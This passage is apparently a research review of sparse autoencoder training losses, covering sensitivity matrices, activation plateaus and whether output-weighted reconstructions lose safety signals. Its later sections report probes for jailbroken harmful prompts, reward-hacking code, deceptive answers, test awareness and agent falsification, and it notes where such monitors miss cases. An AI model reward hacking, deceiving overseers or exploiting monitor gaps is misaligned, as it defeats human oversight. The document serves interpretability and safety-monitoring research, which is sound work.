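If researchers can name a task in advance and have labels for it, they can fit a probe directly to the original activations when those are available. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over such methods, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Protecting a named task is therefore most useful when the reader has only the reconstruction, or when a person studies the latents to learn how the network represents the property. Equal weighting is the only way to protect a property that nobody has thought of yet.

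Deshpande has tested declared tasks only on artificial activations. The language-model experiments all used small models and equal weighting. As one of several next steps, Deshpande proposes training a language-model SAE to protect a set of real, independently chosen tasks.

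## Whether measured sensitivity predicts the harm done by real errors

The sensitivity matrix G describes the effect of very small errors, but an SAE's errors are much larger and follow patterns that come from its training. If the later layers respond to these errors much as they respond to tiny ones, G is a good guide to which directions can tolerate error. Otherwise, a researcher who relies on G could move error into directions where the measured sensitivity is low but real errors still do harm.

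### Reconstructions and random points at the same distance

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens and replaced each residual-stream activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from it, so that the squared error was equal. In every layer, the reconstructions produced an output KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did and increased the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

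Gurnee found that shrinkage of the reconstructions did not account for the gap. To test whether SAE errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce one another in a way that independent random errors don't, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the 32nd. The reconstruction's KL there was still more than twice that of the random point. A few extreme tokens did not explain the higher average either, because the whole distribution of KL was higher. The gap varied a lot from token to token, however, and many reconstructions did no more harm than a typical random point.

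Gurnee inferred that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the network represents. A reader tried the comparison on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. Random changes were very harmful in GPT-2's first attention layer, so layers seemed to differ in how much noise they tolerate. The reader suggested a less general conclusion than Gurnee's, that SAEs might do better than random noise when the reconstruction is poor and worse when it is good.

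The sensitivity matrix gives another way to read the ratio. For small errors of length ε in random directions, the average output KL is

½ε² × trace(G)/d

where d is the number of coordinates, 768 in GPT-2 small. An SAE error of the same length costs ½e′Ge. If the quadratic formula held at these lengths, a ratio of 3 would mean that the SAE's error lies in directions with three times the average weight. This would be a problem for squared error, but it would not make SAE errors peculiar. The average over all directions could be low simply because it includes many that no real activation uses.

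### A fairer random direction

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pursued this last possibility, which Gurnee had also raised, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the error in Gurnee's random points was spread evenly across directions. A fairer comparison would use random errors that vary most in the same directions as the activations.

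An earlier baseline of this kind was flawed because it partly erased the original activation. It moved the activation towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so the direction of the move was the random vector minus the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that such perturbations change the output more than similar ones that don't subtract the original activation. They instead used as their direction the difference between two random vectors with the right covariance, and also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

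Against these baselines, most of the unusual harm disappeared at layer 6, where SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same output KL as the covariance-matched perturbations. In other layers, the gap generally narrowed, but how much remained varied considerably. Later, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) described the effect as disappearing with the new baseline, which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

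Even with the new baseline, length is not a reliable general measure of an error's harm, because covariance-matched noise changes the output significantly more than evenly spread noise of the same length. But error length could still be a good way to rank ordinary SAEs if their errors all resemble covariance-matched noise. That may be why Gao and colleagues found a clean relationship between MSE and output KL when they varied only the size of the dictionary.

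### Stretching the errors

Lee and Heimersheim also measured how the effect of each error grew as they lengthened it. They moved layer 6 activations in a fixed direction by lengths from 0 to 101 and averaged the output KL over about two million tokens. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

For local SAEs, the curve stayed close to the one for covariance-matched noise. For end-to-end SAEs and those trained with downstream terms, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. End-to-end training had produced errors in directions where the network tolerates long errors, but only up to a limit.

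This is the clearest evidence that errors of equal length can do different amounts of harm when training encourages that difference. It supports taking the output into account, but the curve's sudden rise also supports Olmo and colleagues' concern about gradients taken at the original activation.

In a second set of perturbations, Lee and Heimersheim picked a random latent that was not active in the text and moved the activation along its dictionary direction. For every kind of SAE, this changed the output more than evenly spread noise did. It changed the output more than covariance-matched noise for some SAEs and less for others, depending on the kind of SAE and its L0. The effect was larger for SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

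At an L0 of about 30, latents from the purely end-to-end SAE had the least influence. For small perturbations, latents from the local SAE had more influence than those from the SAE with downstream terms, but the difference shrank as the perturbations grew. Lee and Heimersheim had expected training on the output to find the most influential directions. They suggest that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over activation space, and so partly share the weak influence of evenly spread noise.

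They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the network's performance at a given L0. The test is further limited because it switches on a latent in text where it does not belong. A latent that has little effect there could still be essential in the right context, so low influence in this test is weak evidence that a latent is unimportant.

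### Activation plateaus

The flat start of these curves is an example of an activation plateau, a region around a real activation where changes have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described such plateaus in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Using ten-token texts, they rotated an early activation of GPT-2 small towards a random vector while keeping its length constant. The output KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose quickly. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL rose immediately.

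A 40-degree rotation moves the activation by about 68 percent of its length (2 × sin(20°)), which is more than the average error in the Pythia-410M log. An error of the size SAEs make could therefore stay on the plateau, at least if it points in a random direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature creates a little false activity in others, which the network needs some way to suppress. One reader replied that plateaus would appear even without superposition, because a network that has learned its task should give similar outputs for similar inputs, and training does not require the same stability around vectors that never occur.

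Heimersheim answered that this gives a reason to expect stability but does not explain how the network produces it. The mechanism matters less here than the shape of the response.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that output KL exaggerates the plateau. The KL curve still looked like a step when they changed the activation just before the network converts it to logits, where no later layers could suppress the change. The quadratic formula predicts a flat start because doubling a small error quadruples its KL, so the curve looks flat near zero even when the logits change at a constant rate.

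To avoid this, Giglemiani and colleagues measured how far the final layer's activation moved. As the perturbation grew, the activation moved at a steady rate from the start, and then much faster. On average, it moved fastest at a perturbation length of about 21 units for perturbations towards another real activation, and about 26 units for those towards a random one. Activations at that layer are typically about 56 units long, so the sharp change came at roughly 37 and 47 percent of that length.

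SAE reconstructions also had plateaus around them, so a reconstruction can behave much like a real activation without being exact. Artificial activations, made by combining latents that don't normally occur together, had weaker plateaus. These experiments covered only one early layer of GPT-2 small and changed only the last token.

The edge of a plateau is the closest thing in a network to a masking threshold. Error has little effect within the plateau and much more beyond its edge, and the edge's position depends on the activation, as a masking threshold depends on the sound. But an audio coder can compute the threshold with a fixed formula, while a researcher has to find the edge by perturbing the activation in one direction after another and running the network each time. Error within a plateau still has some effect, and these small effects may add up across tokens when an SAE replaces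 the activations at many of them.

### Why a weight taken at the centre can mislead

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually moved an early activation from its value on the first text to its value on the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output for much of the way, then quickly switched to the second's and stayed close to it. For other pairs, the output changed fairly steadily.

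Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The effect came from the MLPs, the parts of a layer that transform each token's vector separately. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs constant, but changed little when they held the attention outputs constant instead. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. These effects roughly multiply from layer to layer, so a modest difference in each layer becomes large by the end of the network.

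The sensitivity matrix contains the same kind of derivatives, so its weights depend on where the activation lies. This can be misleading. For example, suppose a network has two outputs, each with a probability of 0.5. Along one direction, the logit changes by 0.1 per unit on the plateaus and by 1 per unit in a boundary zone four units wide. One token's activation is ten units away from the zone, and another's is inside it, one unit from the far edge. The reconstruction errors for both tokens point across the zone.

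| Starting point | Length of error | Estimate from weight at the centre | Actual output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | 5 | 0.031 nats | 0.031 nats |
| On the plateau | 14 | 0.245 nats | 1.814 nats |
| In the boundary zone | 5 | 3.125 nats | 0.227 nats |

The estimate is accurate for the short error on the plateau. The long error crosses the whole boundary zone and does more than seven times the estimated harm. The error that starts inside the zone soon reaches the next plateau, where the output almost stops changing, so it does less than a tenth of the estimated harm. The estimate makes this last error look about 13 times as harmful as the long one, although it is actually about an eighth as harmful.

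Measured sensitivity may underestimate the harm of an error more often than it overestimates it, since real activations seem to lie mostly on plateaus. Overestimates could do more damage to a matrix averaged over many tokens, however. A few tokens near a boundary would contribute much of the average, as a minority of sensitive events did in the neutrino model, and for those tokens the weights exaggerate the harm of a large error.

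The slope can change within a plateau, so G may be unreliable even when the error does not reach the edge. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant only within small regions called polytopes, and *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stable regions around activations appear to be much larger than polytopes. An error can therefore pass through many changes of slope without leaving its plateau. Those changes may be small or cancel out, but this has to be measured.

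### The predictable half of the error

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a matrix to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. For instance, if an SAE always leaves out one direction, its error is minus the activation's component along that direction, which a matrix can predict exactly. On text not used for the fit, the matrix explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and often about half.

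The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but this shrinkage was not the main reason the errors were predictable, because the predicted errors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the activations, with a cosine of about 0.5. The length of the error was even easier to predict. A linear formula explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in squared length across tokens, and tokens that were hard for a small SAE to reconstruct were usually hard for a large one.

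Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed L0. This suggests that the linear part contains features the SAE has not learned yet. Training a new SAE on each part gave modest support for this idea. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

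Choosing the latents' strengths with a slower but more accurate method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues compared the harm done by the two parts of the error by adding one part at a time back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. Restoring either part recovered the network's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though linear error may have been slightly more harmful for its size. Size alone predicted the two parts' effects reasonably well, even though they differ in origin and structure.

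This supports squared error, and it comes from a more recent model than GPT-2. But the split was not designed to separate sensitive directions from insensitive ones, so each part could contain a similar mixture of both. A more direct test would be to use G to divide the error into a part along high-weight directions and a part along low-weight directions. If the harm from each part were still proportional to its squared length, sensitivity weighting would add little.

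### Evidence from newer models

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026), a preliminary report, found plateaus in three models other than GPT-2: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. It compared the dictionary directions of SAEs with contrastive directions, each the average difference between two sets of matched texts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin equivalents. Moving an activation along a contrastive direction changed the activations in later layers after a fairly small rotation. SAE directions mostly required a much larger rotation, about as large as random directions required.

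The report treats this as evidence against SAEs finding the features that the network computes with. It is also a reason not to assume that an error along a latent's direction is especially harmful. But the tests used only three contrasts, with ten texts for each, and English to Mandarin is a much broader change than most latents represent.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured the shape of the plateau's edge. If a quadratic form determines where the edge lies, the edges for mixtures of two directions trace an ellipse once each direction is rescaled by its own distance to the edge. The researchers fitted a more general curve whose exponent is 2 for an ellipse. A higher exponent means the network tolerates a mixture better than a quadratic form predicts.

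Random directions and principal components had average exponents of about 2.0 in this test. Contrastive directions averaged 2.42, and the most active SAE latents, tested only in Gemma 2 9B, averaged 2.28. At an exponent of 2.28, an even mixture of two latents can be about 4 percent longer than an ellipse would allow. If the same formula held for even mixtures of 32 latents, the difference would be about 24 percent.

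A quadratic form therefore describes the shape of the edge fairly well in the directions tested. This does not validate G, because G comes from slopes at the centre and may give the wrong distance to the edge. The researchers set the scale by finding the edge in each direction, which sensitivity weighting is meant to avoid.

Most of the direct evidence about whole SAE errors still comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, including the comparison with random points at equal distance and the curves for end-to-end SAEs. The experiments on newer models, none with more than nine billion parameters, cover plateaus, individual directions and the split of error into linear and nonlinear parts.

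### Ranking real errors

The most direct test is to collect many real SAE errors and check which measure best ranks them by actual output KL. Picozzi's test in Pythia-410M was close to this, but it removed single latents, and Olmo and colleagues' test used random perturbations.

Comparing a few SAEs by their averages would not be enough to test whether sensitivity predicts harm. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, the Pythia-160M SAE with eight active latents had shorter errors, relative to the activations, than the Pythia-70M SAE (48.5 against 50.6 percent), but raised the loss slightly more (67 against 63 percent). The confidence intervals overlap so much that this provides almost no evidence about how well error length predicts harm. Ranking individual errors within one model would provide thousands of comparisons and avoid the differences between models.

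For each error, a researcher would splice in the reconstruction at one token and add up the output KL at that token and all later ones. There would be three candidate measures:

- the squared length of the error
- the weighted error, ½e′Ge, with the token's own G
- the weighted error with a single G averaged over separate text.

The second measure can be computed without building G. Automatic differentiation can propagate the error through the later layers to give Je, which determines the estimated KL at each token.

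The ranking should compare errors of similar length, because longer errors tend to do more harm however it is measured, which could make all three measures look good. The errors should come from several kinds of SAE, including end-to-end ones. Testing covariance-matched noise of the same lengths would show whether a measure works only for random errors. A second round should splice in errors across whole sequences, since errors at different tokens can combine.

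Shrinking each error would show where the quadratic formula fails. If the formula holds, an error shrunk to a tenth of its length does a hundredth of the harm. If the full error did far more or far less than 100 times the harm of the shrunken one, it would be outside the region that G describes.

If squared length ranks errors of different shapes as well as the weighted measures do, the simpler loss is the better choice. If the averaged G does nearly as well as each token's own G, one change of coordinates before ordinary SAE training would give most of the benefit. If the weighted measures rank the shrunken errors well but the full-length errors poorly, researchers who care about the output would do better to train on the spliced network, at least for the final part of training.

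## Whether ignoring what later layers ignore hides safety-relevant signal

Even if a sensitivity matrix could predict exactly how much each reconstruction error harms a model's predictions, researchers would still disagree about whether to train an SAE on it, because errors that barely change the predictions can still lose useful information. A safety researcher may want to know whether the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or tests from real use. That information may have little effect on the next token, in which case the training would put little weight on reconstructing it.

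### Why a useful signal can have a low weight

A network may compute information and then not act on it. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, including some with jailbreaks, which are additions that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They labelled a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked, and the probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The activations can therefore mark a request as harmful even when the model does not refuse it. This information may affect the answer in other ways, so a loss based on the output may give it some weight, but only to the extent that it changes the output.

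Some information affects the output only on rare inputs. For example, a direction might change the answer when a user describes an overdose but have no effect otherwise. Its weight is high on those inputs but close to zero on average.

An activation near the start of a long task might also influence a choice the model makes a thousand tokens later without changing the next word. A sensitivity matrix that adds up the effects on all later tokens includes this influence only if the training texts are long enough. Braun and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so their loss could not include effects further away than that.

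Some methods measure an activation's importance only by its effect on the next token. For each token, *ScopeSAE* selects the layer whose activation has the largest estimated effect on the next token's probability, and it trains one SAE on the selected activations. With 64 active latents, splicing in the reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20. The paper attributes this to the SAE removing parts of the activation orthogonal to the direction that matters for the prediction, but some of the gain might instead come from the selection step, which uses the true next token. The selection step also gives a low score to any activation that matters only to later predictions.

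Output KL can also understate a delayed effect because it measures changes in probability, not their consequences. Suppose dropping a direction raises the chance that an agent's next token begins a harmful command from 1 to 3 percent. The output KL at that token is only about 0.009 nats, although the harmful command is three times as likely.

### One input in 100,000

In the rare-input case, a direction might have a weight of 100 on one input in 100,000 and zero on all others, so its average weight is 0.001. An ordinary direction might have a weight of 1 on every input. Both directions have a variance of 0.01.

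The expected error from dropping a direction is half its variance times its weight. This is 0.005 nats for the ordinary direction and 0.000005 nats for the rarely used one, a thousand times less. An SAE trained to minimize the average error would drop the rarely used direction first. But on the one input where that direction matters, dropping it causes an error of about 0.5 nats, enough to shift a prediction split evenly between two outputs to about 90/10.

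Squared error doesn't include the weights, so whether minimizing it preserves a direction depends on how much the activations vary along that direction. The table adds a third direction, which also has a weight of 100 on one input in 100,000. The activations along it have a squared size of 0.01 on those rare inputs and are zero on all others.

| | Ordinary direction | Rarely used, varies on every input | Rarely used, active only on rare inputs |
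|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error from dropping it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cost estimated from the average weight | 0.005 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |
| Cost averaged over inputs, each with its own weight | 0.005 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats | 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats |
| Cost on a rare input | 0.005 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |

Squared error treats the first two directions alike, so an SAE trained on it would be as likely to keep the rarely used direction as the ordinary one. It would drop the third direction, which contributes 100,000 times less variance. Activations on the rare inputs would have to extend about 316 times further along the third direction for it to contribute as much variance as the ordinary one. Squared error therefore protects information that a network computes all the time and seldom uses, but not information that it seldom computes.

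The average weight is also hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the rare ones, and if it includes none, the estimated weight is exactly zero.

The average output KL after training would not reveal the problem either, because losing the rarely used direction adds only 0.000005 nats to it, while splicing in an SAE often raises the loss by about 0.1. Deshpande's SAEs for GPT-2 were a milder case. They were less accurate at choosing the right name, but this did not show up in the average output KL.

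### A direction that one SAE kept and another dropped

Braun and colleagues describe a direction that an SAE trained to minimize squared error represented and an SAE trained to preserve the model's output largely ignored. It is the direction of largest variance in GPT-2 small's activations before the eleventh of its twelve layers. Along this direction, the first token of a text has extreme values, the tokens that separate documents are smaller outliers, and all other tokens lie close together.

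The SAE trained on output KL plus squared error at later layers dropped the direction. The correlation between the activations' components along the direction and those of its reconstructions was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at other tokens. The local SAE preserved the direction faithfully at all tokens.

They then tested whether the network needed the direction after the first token. At every later position, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. The output KL was only 0.01 nats, lower than for any of the 29 directions with the next-largest variances.

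Dropping the direction seems to have made the dictionary simpler. In one region of a map of both dictionaries, the local SAE had 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while the other SAE had two. The researchers found no common theme in what the latents in this region responded to. A supporter of output weighting could reasonably say that the local SAE had used hundreds of latents for something of little use.

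The experiment confirms that output-based training can discard a direction that squared error keeps. Nobody tested what a probe could read from that direction, so the experiment does not show that anything valuable was lost. In Delisle and Tan's results for Qwen, the dominant direction was useless to linear classifiers, which suggests that the loss may be harmless.

The test also could not have detected a direction that the network uses only rarely, because an average of 0.01 nats is 2,000 times the contribution of the rarely used direction in the example. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, so a direction that matters only on other kinds of text is unimportant by their definition.

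### Harmful intent on new prompts

Studies of safety probes show how much information existing SAEs lose. Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another, with four jailbreaks added to some of the harmful prompts. A second test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks, and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding instruction in capital letters.

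They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and more than 0.999 on new ones. The table shows how much worse probes did when trained on SAE reconstructions.

| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
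| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstructions seemed to preserve everything the probe needed. On new prompts, the proportion of pairs ranked wrongly rose from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss.

Probes on a few SAE latents also did almost perfectly on familiar prompts once they could use enough latents, but they transferred less well than probes on the full activations. Smith and colleagues had expected a short list of meaningful latents to generalize better. One possible reason is that harmful intent does not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The result for full reconstructions is easier to interpret, because a probe that can use every coordinate does worse only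 if the SAE has discarded or distorted information the probe needs.

Results on other datasets are mostly similar. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE latents on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally did better. It also did at least as well when one answer made up as little as 5 percent of the examples. Their datasets cover general concepts, not safety. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary size mattered little. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

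Smith and colleagues cite one exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues on the misuse of biology, in which SAE latents had a slight advantage over activations because the classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The study did not test whether the SAE's loss function mattered.

### Reward hacking and truthfulness

The largest loss in these studies came from a probe for reward hacking, here meaning code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published probe to Qwen3-8B and a published SAE for the same layer. A linear probe's reading of an activation is exactly the sum of its readings of the reconstruction and of the error, so they could measure how much of the signal was in each. The probe's readings for reward-hacking code and other code differed by 3.84.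 The reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this difference, or 26 percent, and the error for the other 74 percent.

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third of the probe's decisions on the reconstructions but almost none on the original activations. Studying only the latents would therefore have explained the smaller part of the signal. However, the probe's weights stayed fixed, and a probe refitted to the reconstructions might recover more of the signal.

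In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues compared what a truth probe detects with what the model's answer depends on. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE by their alignment with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 latents, though by chance they would have shared between two and three.

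The table compares the effect of removing 16 latents from the top of the probe's list with the effect of removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists.

| | Most aligned with the probe | High on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Length removed, relative to the activation | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Output KL | 0.05 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Answers changed | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| Relative shift in the probe's reading | 0.16 | 0.05 |

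Squared error grows with the square of the length removed, so its penalty for losing the probe's latents would be about six times its penalty for losing the latents on both lists. Under output KL, the penalty for losing the probe's latents would be less than half that for losing the latents on both lists. Moving from squared error to output KL would therefore give less protection to the latents that the truth probe reads most directly. This evidence comes from removing latents from an existing SAE, so it does not show what an SAE trained on the output would learn.

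The model also uses the truth signal. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers, so a sensitivity-weighted loss would penalize an SAE to some extent for dropping it. Gradients were again a poor predictor of the effect of removing latents. Removing the 16 latents with the highest gradients changed only 5.4 percent of answers, fewer than removing the 16 most aligned with the probe.

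### The missing experiment

Recent work on deception by agents and on test awareness has concentrated on the original activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to distinguish tests from real use, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in the two settings. The experiments show where to look for such a signal but not whether an SAE's reconstruction would preserve it.

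*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of tool-using Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss most cases at a strict threshold, and a reconstruction that lowers the AUROC slightly might lower detection much more.

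Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which probes on activations detected deceptive behaviour better than probes on SAE latents.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an SAE with a sensitivity-weighted loss and tested what happened to signals of harmful intent, deception or test awareness. Karvonen came closest by evaluating SAEs trained partly on output KL, but the tests covered ordinary concepts and the results were mixed. The claim that output weighting hides safety-relevant signals is therefore supported only by argument so far.

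A researcher could test this fairly easily by repeating Smith and colleagues' experiment with SAEs trained on squared error, on a sensitivity-weighted loss, and on the two combined, all with the same L0. If probes on the sensitivity-weighted reconstructions did worse on the new jailbreaks, that would directly support the argument. If they did as well or better, the concern would be weaker, at least for harmful intent.

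### How much unused information matters

Against much of this, supporters of output weighting can reasonably argue that a direction cannot cause harmful behaviour if it affects no prediction, on any input or at any later token. A monitor can still read that direction from the original activations. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes on activations to be a practical, low-cost way to monitor frontier models.

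Training on squared error can also discard safety-relevant signal. The harmful-intent probes lost accuracy on reconstructions from SAEs trained this way. Squared error can even be riskier than sensitivity weighting when a signal has low variance but a large effect on the output. Suppose a direction controls whether the model refuses a request, and has a variance of 0.0001 and a weight of 100 on every input. Dropping it adds 0.005 nats to the weighted error, the same as dropping the ordinary direction in the earlier example, but adds only a hundredth as much squared error. A sensitivity-weighted SAE would be more likely to keep it.

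Researchers measure sensitivity for one version of a network on one collection of text, but further training can change which directions matter. Suppose a network with two possible outputs computes its logit as 3a₁ and ignores the activation a₂. The weight on a₂ is zero, so a sensitivity-weighted SAE may drop it, even though it carries information the network could later use. If fine-tuning changes only the coefficient on a₂, from 0 to 1, the logit becomes 3a₁ + a₂, and the weight on a₂ rises to 0.25 when the two outputs are equally likely.

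The researcher could then measure the weights again and train a new SAE, but the old one would have given no warning. The closest real example is the neutrino model, where the second head relied on a latent that the first had hardly used. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens when developers fine-tune a language model, so it is hard to say how heavily to weight errors in unused directions.

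New inputs can change the sensitivity weights without any training, for instance when a model starts working as an agent. The results on new jailbreaks show that performance on familiar text can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar text, although they concern a probe, not how the network itself uses the information.

Reading the original activations solves the problem only for signals researchers can already name and label. Smith and colleagues note that SAEs and other methods that don't need labels attract safety researchers partly because they might reveal features nobody anticipated. Researchers are unlikely to discover such a feature if the dictionary omits it.

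### Ways to reduce the risk

Giving each input its own weights removes the error that comes from averaging. In the case where the direction is active only on rare inputs, the estimated saving from a latent for it is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token with the average weight and 5 × 10⁻⁶ with each input's own weight. The second figure equals the saving from a latent that is active on one token in 1,000 and saves 0.005 nats each time, so it is reasonable to include the rare latent in the dictionary.

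This requires a gradient for every training token, and the SAE still has few chances to learn the latent, since a run of 100 million tokens would contain about 1,000 examples. These examples would cause occasional large updates, which common training safeguards may limit. Braun and colleagues, for instance, capped the size of their gradients and noted that after the start of training the cap affected only occasional spikes. Weights for each input also don't help with information that the network never uses, or with inputs missing from the training text.

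Researchers can add the missing inputs if they know what to look for. Raising the frequency of the rare inputs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would raise the direction's average weight from 0.001 to 0.1. Matching the ordinary direction would require a frequency of one in 100. Adding these inputs also helps under squared error, because a direction that is active more often contributes more variance.

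Safety data is usually scarce, however. *SAFER* (2025) trains an SAE on general text, then fine-tunes it on a small safety dataset. The SAE is for a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that probes lost on new prompts, and adding the prompts used to train the probes made no significant difference. More relevant data therefore seems to help, but in that case most of the loss remained. Latents that specialize in the added data also leave fewer for ordinary text.

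A uniform floor adds the small weight α in every direction, so it doesn't require guessing which inputs matter. But with α = 0.001, the rarely used direction has a total weight of only 0.002, about 500 times less than the ordinary one. Raising it to a tenth of the ordinary direction's weight takes an α of about 0.11. An α that large would again reward the SAE for representing high-variance directions that the later layers ignore, such as the one that took up so many latents in GPT-2. The floor also protects directions in proportion to their variance, so it does little for a faint signal.

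Mixed losses work similarly but measure the effect on the output by splicing the reconstruction into the model. Karvonen's short finetune makes this the easiest remedy to add to an existing SAE, and Karvonen suggests that it reduces the risk of missing important signals in circuit analysis. That holds for signals that affect the output on the training text. Other signals are protected only by the squared-error term, which makes up half of the loss during the finetune. A decoder-preserving term could protect a signal directly, but only one that the researcher had named in advance.

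The last remedy is to leave the SAE unchanged and run a probe on its reconstruction error. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives this error and takes almost no compute. In the reward-hacking case, this would have recovered the 74 percent of the signal that the reconstruction missed. The main drawback is that the results are harder to interpret, because the error has no dictionary of readable latents and a probe still needs labels.

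Without labels, a researcher could look for inputs where the error is unusually long. Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula predicts most of the variation in the error's squared length, so a large departure from the prediction might indicate something the SAE had not learned to describe. Nobody appears to have tested this as a safety alarm, and it would be hard to use for rare signals. If one input in 100,000 is dangerous, an alarm that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless inputs produces about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous input.
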